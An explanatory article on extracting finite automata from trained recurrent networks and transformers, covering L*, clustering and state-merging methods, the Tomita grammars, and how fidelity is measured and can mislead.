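# Benchmarks and fidelity measures for automaton extraction

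## Extracting an automaton from a trained network, and what it is compared with

Automaton extraction converts a trained neural network into a finite-state machine that should behave the same way. The networks read sequences, such as strings of characters or logs of events, and give an answer about each one. What they have learned is stored in numerical parameters, often millions of them, that nobody can read directly. A finite-state machine can be drawn as a diagram of circles and arrows, which a person can follow by hand if it is small enough. Giles and colleagues first proposed such a conversion for recurrent networks in the early 1990s, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026). In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) mention uses that include explaining a model's decisions, debugging faulty inputs and comparing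 snapshots of a network during training.

All of these uses depend on the machine being a good description of the network. Checking that takes some vocabulary from formal language theory.

### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. Over the alphabet {0, 1}, the strings include 1, 0110 and the empty string, which has no symbols. A language is any set of strings. For example, parity is the set of all strings with an odd number of 1s.

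A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. Each state has exactly one transition for each symbol. To classify a string, the automaton begins in the start state and follows one transition per symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A set of strings is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those strings. Recognizing a regular language takes a fixed amount of memory, however long the string is, so the language of correctly nested brackets with no depth limit is not regular.

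Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd". The automaton starts in "even", switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0. Only "odd" is accepting. On 0110, it moves from "even" to "odd" and back to "even", so it rejects the string.

Many automata accept the same language. A wasteful parity machine could count 1s modulo 4 and accept on a count of one or three. Among all of them, though, there is a single smallest one, apart from the names of its states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, use in a machine-checked proof, gives its size. Two strings u and v count as equivalent for a language L if no continuation separates them:

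u ≡ v if and only if, for every string z, uz is in L exactly when vz is in L.

The minimal DFA has one state for each class this relation produces. For parity it has two, because it only has to track whether the string so far contains an even or odd number of 1s. When training examples come from a regular language, that language is called the target language, and its minimal DFA is called the true machine.

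### What a network does with a string

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a vector of real numbers, and updates it at each step by h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t encodes the current symbol and f has learned parameters. After the last symbol, a classifier accepts or rejects the string based on the final hidden state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, call the network and classifier together an RNN-acceptor. The strings it accepts make up the network's language, which may differ from the target language.

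An RNN-acceptor is a kind of deterministic automaton, with a start state, transitions and an accept-or-reject verdict for each state. But its states are vectors, there may be infinitely many of them, and its language need not be regular. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) point out in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* that some architectures can count, in which case there may be no DFA that describes the network completely.

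There are still good reasons to expect a well-trained network to contain a finite-state machine. Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN which robustly models a regular language must organise its state space to correspond to the target automaton. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed this structure forming during training. They trained an RNN with 100 hidden units on every parity string of up to 10 symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string and prefix. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and the network became correct on strings of every length they tried, up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output, so merging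 them lost no information needed to compute parity.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no hidden state that it updates symbol by symbol, but it returns an answer for every string, so a researcher can query it in the same way. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this and used the activations just before the output layer in place of a hidden state. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first built a continuous-state imitation of the transformer and then extracted a DFA from the imitation. Adriaensen and Maene object that such an automaton corresponds to the internal states of the imitation, not those of the transformer.

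### Clustering, querying and merging

The oldest methods group hidden states into clusters and treat each cluster as one state of the automaton. In 1996, Omlin and Giles cut every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals. This works for tiny networks, but 8 hidden units with three intervals each already give 3^8 = 6,561 cells. Later work mostly uses clustering algorithms such as k-means. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, run the network on a set of strings, cluster the hidden states that occur, keep the most frequently observed transitions between clusters, and reduce the result to a minimal DFA. The researcher has to choose how finely to divide the space before extraction begins. Weiss and colleagues note that people try several settings and keep the "best" automaton, for example the one that agrees most often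 with the network on a test set. If the published score comes from the same test set, it is somewhat inflated.

Query learning extracts an automaton by querying the network. The standard algorithm is Angluin's L* from 1987, which Weiss and colleagues were the first to apply to a given RNN. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a string by running the network on it. An equivalence query checks whether a candidate automaton matches the network, and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a string that the two classify differently.

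L* can build the two-state parity machine from only five membership queries. It first queries the empty string, 0 and 1, and the answers are no, no and yes. Because the answer for 1 differs from that for the empty string, 1 must lead to a new state, so L* also queries 10 and 11. The answers, yes and no, show that 0 preserves the new state and 1 leads back to the old one. L* then submits the machine for an equivalence query.

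The method then depends on the equivalence query, which nobody knows how to answer exactly for a network. Weiss and colleagues judged the problem "likely to be intractable". *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) went further for a related case, proving that no algorithm can decide in general whether a weighted automaton and an RNN language model with the common ReLU activation assign the same weights to all strings. The proof assumes unlimited precision, which real networks lack, but the paper also shows that the problem is EXP-hard even over a finite set of strings.

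Researchers therefore approximate, some by testing random strings. Weiss and colleagues divide the hidden states into a coarse set of regions, build a second automaton from those regions, and compare it with the one from L*. When the two automata disagree on a string, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the other is wrong, the regions need splitting. Extraction stops when the two automata agree, although agreement does not prove that either matches the network. Extraction may also stop at a limit on time or size, since for some networks the automaton grew past 30,000 states.

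Mascherbauer and Aichernig identify which guarantees of L* still hold when the equivalence check is approximate. If the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* terminates, and its result is never larger than the minimal DFA of that language. Guaranteeing a correct result also requires an equivalence check that confirms only correct candidates, which random testing cannot ensure. When a network answers the queries, the language being learned is the network's, so an extraction that stops too early gives a DFA that is too simple for the network. That DFA can still be the correct one for the target language.

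State merging starts from a fixed sample of strings. Merrill and Tsilivis run the network on each string, record its answer for every prefix, and arrange the prefixes in a tree with one state per prefix. The tree reproduces the network's answers on the sample but does not generalise to unseen strings. They then merge pairs of states that have the same answer and nearly parallel hidden states (cosine similarity above 0.99 in their main experiments). Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length. A final minimisation step removes redundant states without changing the language. The method needs no equivalence queries, but its result depends heavily on the similarity threshold. On the language of repeated ab, a loose threshold of 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string.

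### Target, network and automaton

An experiment on an artificial language involves a target language, a trained network and an extracted automaton, and any two of them can differ.

| Comparison | Name | How it can be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Network with target | The network's accuracy | By testing strings |
| Automaton with network | Fidelity | By testing strings or searching for counterexamples |
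| Automaton with target | The automaton's accuracy, or recovery if the two are equivalent | Exactly, when the true machine is known |

Researchers can settle only the last row's comparison with certainty, because it is between two DFAs. A program can run both DFAs side by side and explore every reachable pair of states, which will find a string that separates them if one exists. The rows that involve the network, which is what researchers set out to describe, have no such procedure, for the same reasons that make equivalence queries hard.

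Wang and colleagues report accuracy, fidelity and a "success rate", which they describe as the share of trials that produce a DFA identical to the true one. Their formula, however, counts the trials in which the DFA scores 100% on the test set, and a wrong DFA can do that if its errors fall on strings outside the set. *Tensorized Automata* (2026) uses one count for agreement on every word of up to six symbols and a separate check for equivalence with the minimal DFA.

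An extracted automaton can recover the target language without being faithful to the network. Suppose a team trains a network on parity with strings of up to 20 symbols. The network classifies all of these correctly but rejects every longer string. The team runs L*, which proposes the two-state parity automaton after five membership queries. For the equivalence query, the team compares the automaton with the network on random strings of up to 20 symbols, finds no counterexample and stops.

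This extraction is perfect when judged against the target, because it recovered the true machine. But the automaton accepts a 1 followed by twenty 0s, and the network rejects it. On random strings of 100 symbols, the automaton accepts the half with an odd number of 1s and the network accepts none, so fidelity is 50%. A one-state automaton that rejects everything would have 100% fidelity on those strings.

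A faithful automaton does exist here, because the network's language is finite and therefore regular. Its minimal DFA has 41 states, since it must track the length up to 20 as well as the parity. A better search for counterexamples would push L* towards those 41 states. But this better extraction would look like a failure if scored against the true machine, because it would have too many states and only 50% accuracy on long strings. Similarly, in practice, Adriaensen and Maene extracted the exact parity machine in two of three runs from transformers that averaged about chance on long strings.

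Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, described a conflict between accuracy and fidelity that affects all rules extracted from neural networks. When the network gets a test example wrong, the rules lose accuracy if they copy the error and fidelity if they correct it, so they cannot have both in full. Zhou argued that the choice should depend on the goal. Someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier, and uses the network only to get one, should ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy, since rules that outperform it "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works". *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* pursues the first goal, altering the network's design and training to get more accurate machines out of it. Weiss and colleagues pursue the second, with the stated aim of extracting a DFA that classifies strings as the network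 does.

Zhou's distinction is hard to test on a network that makes no mistakes. If the network's language equals the target language, fidelity and accuracy are the same number on any set of strings, and an automaton that recovers the target also describes the network perfectly. Merrill and Tsilivis worked close to this case, because they confirmed before extraction that their networks scored 100% on strings longer than those in training. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), the networks score 100% on six of the seven Tomita languages, the small regular languages that are the field's usual benchmark, and 99.89% on the other. On such networks, a method that follows the network closely and one that merely favours simple machines can score the same. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) concludes more broadly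 that any experiment comparing extraction algorithms is biased by how the networks were trained.

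## The seven Tomita grammars

The seven Tomita languages come from *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing* (Tomita, 1982), a conference paper about learning finite automata from examples, not about neural networks. Tomita's program received some strings to accept and some to reject, and revised a candidate automaton until it classified all of them correctly. Strictly speaking, a grammar is a set of rules that generates a language, but researchers use "Tomita grammar" and "Tomita language" interchangeably.

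Researchers working on recurrent networks adopted the languages about a decade later. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, list Pollack (1991), Watrous and Kuhn (1992) and Miller and Giles (1993) among those who used them. The main question then was whether a network could learn a regular language from examples at all. Extraction researchers needed trained networks with a known target, so they adopted the same languages. In 2022, Merrill and Tsilivis called them the standard benchmark for extraction from RNNs, and *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) still uses them, along with languages of nested brackets.

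Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, say the Tomita grammars are popular because the true DFAs are available. With real data, nobody knows which DFA defines the data, or whether any DFA does, and Wang and colleagues believe this uncertainty would affect any conclusion about whether extraction works. This is a good argument for using the grammars to measure recovery, but it is weaker for measuring fidelity.

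### Definitions and string counts

In the table, a run is a stretch of one symbol that cannot be extended in either direction. A sink is a rejecting state that the automaton can never leave. All seven grammars accept the empty string.

| Grammar | Accepts | Accepted example | Rejected example | States of the minimal DFA | Accepted at n = 10 (of 1,024) | Accepted at n = 20 (of 1,048,576) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
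| 1 | Only 1s | 111 | 101 | 2 (1 + sink) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 1010 | 1001 | 3 (2 + sink) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s directly followed by an odd run of 0s | 1001 | 101 | 5 (4 + sink) | 312 | 93,760 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 00100 | 10001 | 4 (3 + sink) | 504 | 223,317 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0101 | 0111 | 4 (no sink) | 512 | 524,288 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 11110 | 110 | 3 (no sink) | 342 | 349,526 |
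| 7 | Some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 001011 | 1010 | 5 (4 + sink) | 176 | 1,351 |

The count for grammar 4 follows from how an accepted string can end. If it has at least three symbols, it ends in 1, 10 or 100, and the part before that ending can be any shorter accepted string. Writing a_n for the number of accepted strings of length n, this gives

a_n = a_{n−1} + a_{n−2} + a_{n−3}.

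The numbers of accepted strings of lengths 0 through 10 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 81, 149, 274 and 504. Each extra symbol multiplies the count by about 1.84, while the number of all strings doubles, so the accepted share falls from 49% at length 10 to 21% at length 20.

Grammar 7 falls much faster. The first symbol and the places where the symbol changes determine a string completely. A string of length n has n − 1 places where a change could occur. Grammar 7 allows up to three changes if the string starts with 0 and up to two if it starts with 1, so the count is

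2 + 2·C(n−1, 1) + 2·C(n−1, 2) + C(n−1, 3),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k places out of m. For n = 20 this is 2 + 38 + 342 + 969 = 1,351. Wang and colleagues give the same formula, although their list of patterns misprints the longest one as starting with 1. At length 20 an automaton that rejects everything is therefore right about 99.87% of all strings.

Grammars 2 and 5 accept nothing at all at odd lengths.

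### Two versions of grammar 3

The wording of grammar 3 varies between papers. Wang and colleagues require an odd number of consecutive 1s to be followed by an even number of consecutive 0s. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* reverses the order and forbids substrings made of an odd number of 0s and then an odd number of 1s. If "substrings" means complete runs, this only swaps the two symbols, which changes neither the shape of the automaton nor the string counts. Read literally, however, the rule forbids 01 itself, so it allows only strings of 1s followed by 0s, of which there are 11 at length 10. A similar but harmless swap occurs in grammar 4, where Merrill and Tsilivis forbid aaa even though their a stands for 1 in the other grammars.

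A less visible difference does change the language. Weiss and colleagues define grammar 3 by a regular expression for the strings it rejects, and in their version an odd run of 1s rules out an odd run of 0s anywhere later in the string, not just immediately after. The shortest string on which the versions disagree is 100110. The version in the table accepts it because the single 1 is followed by two 0s and the single 0 follows two 1s. The Weiss version rejects it because the single 0 comes later than the single 1.

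Both versions need five states, and their automata differ in only one transition. But the version Weiss and colleagues use accepts 274 strings of length 10 and 52,401 of length 20, while the other accepts 312 and 93,760. The entropy values that Wang and colleagues publish for grammar 3 match the larger counts. A perfect extraction under one definition would therefore fail under the other, and checking that the automaton has five states would not reveal the mix-up.

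### Three to six states, or at most five

Papers also report different sizes for the true machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, give "between three and six states", and the 2018 comparative study repeats this. Weiss and colleagues give the largest machine five states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* also gives a maximum of five, for grammars 3 and 7.

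Counting the sink state differently does not explain the disagreement, because the machines have two to five states with it and one to four without it. The higher reported range also conflicts with other figures in the same two papers. The 2017 paper gives 5, 4 and 5 states for grammars 3, 4 and 7, and the 2018 paper gives two for grammar 1. In the 2018 paper, the length of the shortest training strings is supposed to equal the machine's number of states. For grammars 1 to 6 those lengths are 1, 2, 4, 3, 4 and 3, which match the state counts without the sink.

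An end marker could account for the range. In both papers, every string ends with a third symbol, 2, that signals the network to stop. An automaton that also had to read this marker would need an extra accepting state to enter afterwards and, for grammars 5 and 6, a sink state. The sizes would then be 3, 4, 6, 5, 6, 5 and 6. Neither paper gives this explanation, so it is only a guess. The correct maximum for the grammars as usually defined is five states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, also obtained minimal machines with 2, 3, 5, 4, 4 and 5 states for grammars 1 to 5 and 7.

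The sink does explain some smaller discrepancies. Merrill and Tsilivis treat a missing transition as an error and leave the error state out of the count, so their machine for grammar 2 has two states where the table has three. The minimum length of the training strings also affects the count. Wang and colleagues trained their 2017 networks only on strings of at least three symbols, and the automata they extracted for grammars 3, 4 and 7 had 6, 5 and 7 states, including extra states that enforced this minimum.

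### Why grammars 5 and 6 come out hardest

In the 2018 study, Wang and colleagues rank the grammars using two measures of how the accepted and rejected strings relate. The number of states is an obvious alternative, but it puts grammar 6 among the easiest.

The first is a kind of entropy. Take all 2^N strings of length N, put them in random order, and count how often two neighbours have different labels. If m_p strings are accepted and m_n are rejected, the expected number of label changes is

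E[F] = 2·m_p·m_n / 2^N.

The entropy at length N is H_N = log₂(E[F]) / N, and the entropy of the grammar is the limit of H_N as N grows. At length 10, grammar 5 accepts exactly half of the strings, so E[F] is 512 and H_N is 0.90. Grammar 1 accepts only one string of that length, so E[F] is about 2 and H_N is 0.10.

The second measure is the average edit distance, which is based on the number of symbols one must change to reverse a string's label. Wang and colleagues average this number separately over accepted and rejected strings, then take the mean of the two averages. For grammar 1, changing one symbol is enough to make an accepted string rejected, but making a rejected string accepted requires changing every 0, or about half of its symbols, so the average grows with length. For grammar 5, the average is always 1, because changing any symbol switches both the number of 0s and the number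 of 1s between even and odd, and at even lengths this always reverses the label. Grammar 6 is nearly the same, since any change makes an accepted string rejected and one well-chosen change makes almost any rejected string accepted.

Both measures lead to the same three classes:

| Class | Grammars | How the number of accepted strings grows | Entropy in the limit | Average edit distance at length 14 |
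|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 1, 2, 7 | Like a power of the length, or not at all | 0 | 4.00, 4.00, 1.75 |
| Exponential | 3, 4 | Exponentially, but slower than 2^N | About 0.82 and 0.88 | 1.30, 1.22 |
| Proportional | 5, 6 | As a fixed share of all strings (for grammar 5, at even lengths) | 1 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues argue that grammar 5 is difficult because a network cannot ignore any symbol. One mistake anywhere in the string gives the wrong answer. The grammar's classes are balanced, which normally makes training easier, but its accepted and rejected strings look almost alike.

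Training results broadly support the ranking. In the 2017 experiments of Wang and colleagues, the networks classified the test strings perfectly after 40 passes through the training data on grammars 3 and 4, but needed 800 passes on grammar 5. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports perfect training on grammars 1 to 4 and 7 but not on 5 and 6. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* also found that entropy explained the results better than automaton size, since grammar 7, with five states, gave higher accuracy than some grammars with smaller machines. This result does not fit the informal idea, mentioned by Merrill and Tsilivis, that the languages get harder from 1 to 7. Later researchers have used the classes to choose examples. *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata* (2019), for instance,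 presents results for grammars 1, 3 and 6 as one from each class.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this ranking. First, the classes describe how the grammars behave as strings become very long, while the training strings are short. At length 8, grammar 7 accepts 93 of 256 strings, and its entropy is 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 of grammar 6. Grammar 7's entropy drops to 0.70 by length 14. The 2018 study's training and test strings for grammar 7 had 1 to 16 symbols, so many were at lengths where the grammar is not especially unbalanced.

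The other is that neither measure reflects how a machine would recognise the language. For example, the language of all strings that begin with 1 contains half of the strings at every length, and changing the first symbol always reverses the label. It therefore has an entropy of 1 and an average edit distance of 1, the same as grammar 5, although a network only has to remember the first symbol. Grammar 5 seems to be hard because every symbol matters, which the two measures capture only indirectly.

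### Solving the grammars by random guessing

Schmidhuber and colleagues asked whether benchmarks like these are hard at all. They repeatedly set all of a network's weights to random values between −100 and 100, without any training, until the network classified every training string correctly. The training set had 50 strings from each class, each 500 to 600 symbols long. The successful networks classified at least 99% of 100 new test strings correctly.

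They tested this on three of the Tomita grammars with two network designs. One was fully connected with one to three hidden units, and the other had ten hidden units and fewer connections. For comparison, they cite the number of training sequences that Miller and Giles needed in 1993 with conventional learning.

| Grammar | Average guesses, 1–3 hidden units | Average guesses, 10 hidden units | Training sequences, Miller and Giles |
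|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 288 | 23,000–46,000 |
| 2 | 1,511 | 17,953 | 77,000–200,000 |
| 4 | 13,833 | 35,610 | 46,000–210,000 |

The comparison is rough, because checking one guess can take up to 100 sequences, and these were much longer than the ones Miller and Giles used. Schmidhuber and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary training gives reasonable results on their networks if the training strings are very short. Even without the comparison, the guessing results show that a noticeable fraction of all possible weight settings solves the task. Schmidhuber and colleagues argue that such a task "will not be a convincing benchmark".

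They left out the grammars that involve parity because they had already tested parity separately. Random guessing solved it in an average of 2,906 tries with a single hidden unit and 2,797 with the ten-unit design, fewer than grammar 4 needed with either design. Yet parity has the maximum entropy of 1, and on strings of even length it is the same as grammar 5 with the answers reversed. So the entropy ranking may describe how hard a language is for gradient-based training, which adjusts weights step by step, but it does not describe how rare the solutions are.

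The warning has limits. Schmidhuber and colleagues did not try grammars 3, 5, 6 or 7 themselves, and they note that a task random guessing can solve with one network design may still be a useful test for another. They also consider guessing hopeless for realistic tasks, which need many weights or very precise ones. Adding a little noise to the parity inputs raised the average number of guesses from 2,906 to 41,400. They recommend random guessing as a routine first check on a benchmark and want new benchmarks on which it fails.

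## Agreement on sampled strings

The usual way to measure fidelity is to run the network and the automaton on the same test strings and count how often their answers match. For a network f, an automaton r and a test set X, Wang and colleagues define it as

F(f, r, X) = (number of strings in X that f and r classify alike) / (number of strings in X).

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* uses the same formula under the name "consistency rate".

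The result is an estimate, and what it estimates depends on the test distribution, the rule by which a researcher draws the strings and chooses their lengths. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, makes this explicit. If D(w) is the probability of drawing the string w, the automaton's error is

error = sum of D(w) over all strings w on which automaton and network disagree,

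and sampled fidelity estimates 1 minus this error. Drawing more strings makes the estimate more precise. With 1,000 independent strings and a true agreement of 99%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. But a larger sample hardly helps if D almost never produces the strings on which the two disagree. Nor is there a neutral D to fall back on, because no rule can give infinitely many strings the same probability.

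### Choosing the test strings

The network's own training set is the most convenient sample to test on, and it can contain strings that random sampling would rarely produce. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on balanced parentheses mixed with letters, and made the negative examples by slightly altering the positive ones. They ran L* using up to 1,000 random strings of each length as the equivalence check. In 400 seconds the random search found only two counterexamples, and the resulting automaton agreed with the network on 87.12% of the training set. However, a network usually makes no mistakes on its training strings, so testing on them reveals little about where it departs from the target.

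Weiss and colleagues also tested on uniformly sampled strings, 1,000 at each of several fixed lengths up to 1,000 symbols. For networks trained on random ten-state automata over three symbols, the average agreement was at least 99.8% at every length. That includes a group of three extractions that ran out of time, one of which had grown to 155 states.

Other researchers let the length vary. Merrill and Tsilivis choose it uniformly between 0 and 50. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) end the string with probability p before each new symbol, which gives an average length of 1/p − 1. With p = 0.05 the average is 19 symbols, but about a third of the strings have seven or fewer.

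When one class is rare, researchers often build a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings. Only one in 776 strings of length 20 belongs to grammar 7, so collecting 500 of them by drawing strings at random takes about 388,000 draws. Walking at random through the true machine is faster but can distort the sample, as van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *MLRegTest*, a suite of 1,800 regular languages. One of their languages consists of all strings that contain aa, over an alphabet of 64 symbols. A walk that picks symbols with equal probability writes aa at any given place only once in 4,096 times, so it usually nears the end without one and has to put aa in the last two positions. *MLRegTest* instead weighted the transitions so that every accepted string of a given length was equally likely.

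Testing on strings longer than those in training shows whether the automaton still matches the network on unfamiliar inputs. Adriaensen and Maene used a training length of 32 and tested on strings of 100 symbols, counting only the answers at the last ten positions. They also report an average correct length, which is how far into a string the automaton gets before it first disagrees with the transformer. This is useful because a score at one length does not show where the disagreements begin.

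The strictest test sets contain pairs of strings that differ by a single edit but have opposite labels, and MLRegTest includes such pairs. Van der Poel and colleagues found that networks generally did worse on these pairs and warned that random test data "can mislead researchers" about whether a network has generalised correctly. In a related test, Wang and colleagues made one edit to strings of 200 symbols, leaving the correct label unchanged, and checked whether the network changed its answer. A simple recurrent network trained on grammar 3 kept its answer on only about 4% of accepted strings. Both experiments compare networks with the target, but Wang and colleagues point out that theirs would test fidelity if an extracted automaton replaced the true machine.

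### An automaton that rejects everything

Suppose a network has learned grammar 7 perfectly, and extraction returns a one-state automaton that rejects every string. Because grammar 7 accepts only 1,351 strings of length 20, the automaton agrees with the network on 99.87% of all strings of that length. A random test set of 1,000 such strings contains 1.3 accepted strings on average. No accepted strings appear in 28% of such test sets, and the measured fidelity is then 100%.

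The score depends almost entirely on how the researcher draws the strings:

| Test distribution | Agreement of the reject-everything automaton with the network |
|---|---|
| Uniform strings of length 20 | 99.87% |
| Uniform strings of length 10 | 82.8% |
| Random length from 0 to 50 | 84.3% |
| Stopping probability 0.05 (average length 19) | 67.0% |
| Equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings | 50% |
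| Pairs with opposite labels | 50% |

The random-length scores are lower because grammar 7 accepts every string of up to three symbols and most strings of up to six.

Weiss and colleagues applied k-means clustering to a network trained to recognise simple email addresses and got an automaton that rejected everything, even with 100 clusters and a training set split evenly between the classes. Almost no random string over a 38-symbol alphabet is an email address, so this automaton would have looked nearly perfect on uniformly sampled strings.

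Merrill and Tsilivis had a similar result on grammar 7. Their k-means baseline produced a one-state machine that scored 57.35%, which they describe as roughly chance. Their state counts leave out the sink, so the machine need not have rejected everything. But on uniform strings with lengths from 0 to 50, any machine of that size would score about 16% if it accepted everything and at least 84% otherwise. Their test set must therefore have contained many more strings in the language than uniform sampling gives, which made the failure visible.

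Weiss and colleagues try to stop their own method from ending this way by giving it one accepted and one rejected string to check at every equivalence query. These strings rule out a one-state automaton but not a slightly larger one that is almost as crude.

### Recall, precision and balanced accuracy

Some standard measures separate the two classes. Here they treat the network's answer as the correct one:

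- Recall is the share of the strings accepted by the network that the automaton also accepts.
- Precision is the share of the strings accepted by the automaton that the network also accepts.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two agreement rates, one on the strings the network accepts and one on those it rejects.

For the reject-everything automaton at length 20, recall is 0 out of 1,351 and agreement on rejected strings is 100%, so balanced accuracy is 50%. Precision is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0, although software often prints it as 0. On a test set with 500 strings from each class, raw agreement estimates balanced accuracy, so this automaton would score only 50%.

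Even a balanced set does not reveal every bad automaton. For example, an automaton could accept all of grammar 7 and also the strings made of some 1s, then 0s, then 1s, then 0s, such as 1010. There are C(19, 3) = 969 of these extra strings at length 20.

| Measure at length 20 | Rejects everything | Accepts 969 extra strings |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99.87% | 99.91% |
| Recall | 0% | 100% |
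| Precision | Undefined | 58% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 99.95% |

More than four in ten of the strings that the second automaton accepts should be rejected, yet its balanced accuracy is nearly perfect. The 969 errors are spread over more than a million rejected strings, so a sample of 500 of these strings would contain an error less than half the time. Precision reveals the problem only if it is computed on the original distribution. On the balanced set it would be 99.9%, because that set gives rejected strings much less weight.

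Testing near the boundary between accepted and rejected strings finds errors more often here. Of all rejected strings of length 20, 14,161 become accepted if one symbol changes, and the automaton misclassifies 514 of these. A sample of 500 from the 14,161 would contain about 18 errors.

### Which figures to report

Raw agreement means little without a constant baseline, which is the higher of the agreement rates from accepting every test string and rejecting every test string. If the network accepts a share p of the strings, the baseline is the larger of p and 1 − p. In the grammar 7 example the baseline is 99.87%, so an automaton that scores 99.87% does no better than a constant answer.

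A one-state automaton that always gives the network's more common answer agrees with the network on at least 50% of the sampled strings. Some published scores are below this baseline. For example, Wang and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.40 for a DFA extracted from one type of network after training on grammar 7 with four wrong labels.

The baseline also has to come from the network's answers, not the target's labels. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* uses test sets in which about half of the strings belong to the target language, and it takes agreement well above 50% as a sign that the DFA has captured something. On parity, the transformer is right on 50.13% of the strings, and the DFA agrees with the transformer on 99.63%. But a transformer that gave nearly every string the same answer would also be right about half the time, and a one-state automaton would almost always agree with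 it. The paper does not report what share of the strings the transformer accepts, so the 99.63% is hard to interpret.

In the same table, the continuous imitation of the transformer, from which the DFA was extracted, agrees with the transformer on only 49.94% of the strings. This adds to the doubt because, if all the figures refer to the same strings, the DFA matches the transformer far better than it matches the imitation.

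A useful report would therefore give the rule for drawing strings, their lengths and number, the constant baseline, and the network's own accuracy. It would also give the four counts behind the agreement score, so that readers can calculate recall, precision and balanced accuracy: both accept, both reject, only the network accepts, and only the automaton accepts. A single number loses less information when the data are evenly balanced. Van der Poel and colleagues use plain accuracy on MLRegTest for this reason, and found that it correlated strongly with the alternatives they tried (0.88 with the F-score, which combines precision and recall).

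### How many strings a PAC guarantee needs

When random testing replaces the equivalence query in L*, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory gives the number of strings needed for an error bound e and a failure probability d.

Suppose the automaton's error under D is greater than e. A single random string then fails to reveal a disagreement with probability less than 1 − e. For m independent strings, the probability that all of them fail is less than

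(1 − e)^m ≤ exp(−e·m).

An extraction may make many equivalence queries, and each is another chance to accept a bad automaton. The standard solution is to allow the t-th query a failure probability of d/2^t. These probabilities add up to at most d, however many queries there are. Setting exp(−e·m) equal to d/2^t and solving for m gives

m_t = (1/e)·(ln(1/d) + t·ln 2),

rounded up. For e = 0.001, d = 0.01 and t = 1, this is 1,000 × (4.605 + 0.693), or 5,299 strings. Each later query needs about 693 more, so the tenth needs 11,537.

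The meaning of δ in this formula varies between papers. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015), which credits the formula to Angluin, uses δ for the confidence, so it writes 1 − δ where other papers write δ. Anyone who mistakenly entered a failure probability of 0.01 as δ in that version would test only 704 strings.

The sample is this small because the test passes only if there are no disagreements. Estimating an unknown error rate to within e takes far more strings: ln(2/d)/(2e²) by Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, or about 2.6 million for the same e and d. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this inequality when they check networks against a specification, although their printed formula swaps the two parameters. They found that plain random testing worked poorly in practice.

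### What the guarantee leaves out

The PAC guarantee is only that, with probability at least 1 − d, the extraction will not stop on a passed test with an automaton whose error under D exceeds e. It does not cover an extraction that stops because it reaches a time or size limit. It also requires the test strings to be drawn independently from a single fixed distribution. Model-guided testing has no such guarantee because its strings depend on the current automaton, but it has refuted automata that passed a PAC test.

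The guarantee also does not ensure that the automaton recognizes a rare class. At length 20, the reject-everything automaton has an error of 0.00129 on grammar 7, above the bound of 0.001, and a sample of 5,299 strings would almost certainly include one that it misclassifies. At length 21, its error is below the bound. At length 25, it would pass the first test about two times in three, and the guarantee would be correct, because the automaton disagrees with the network on fewer than one string in 1,000.

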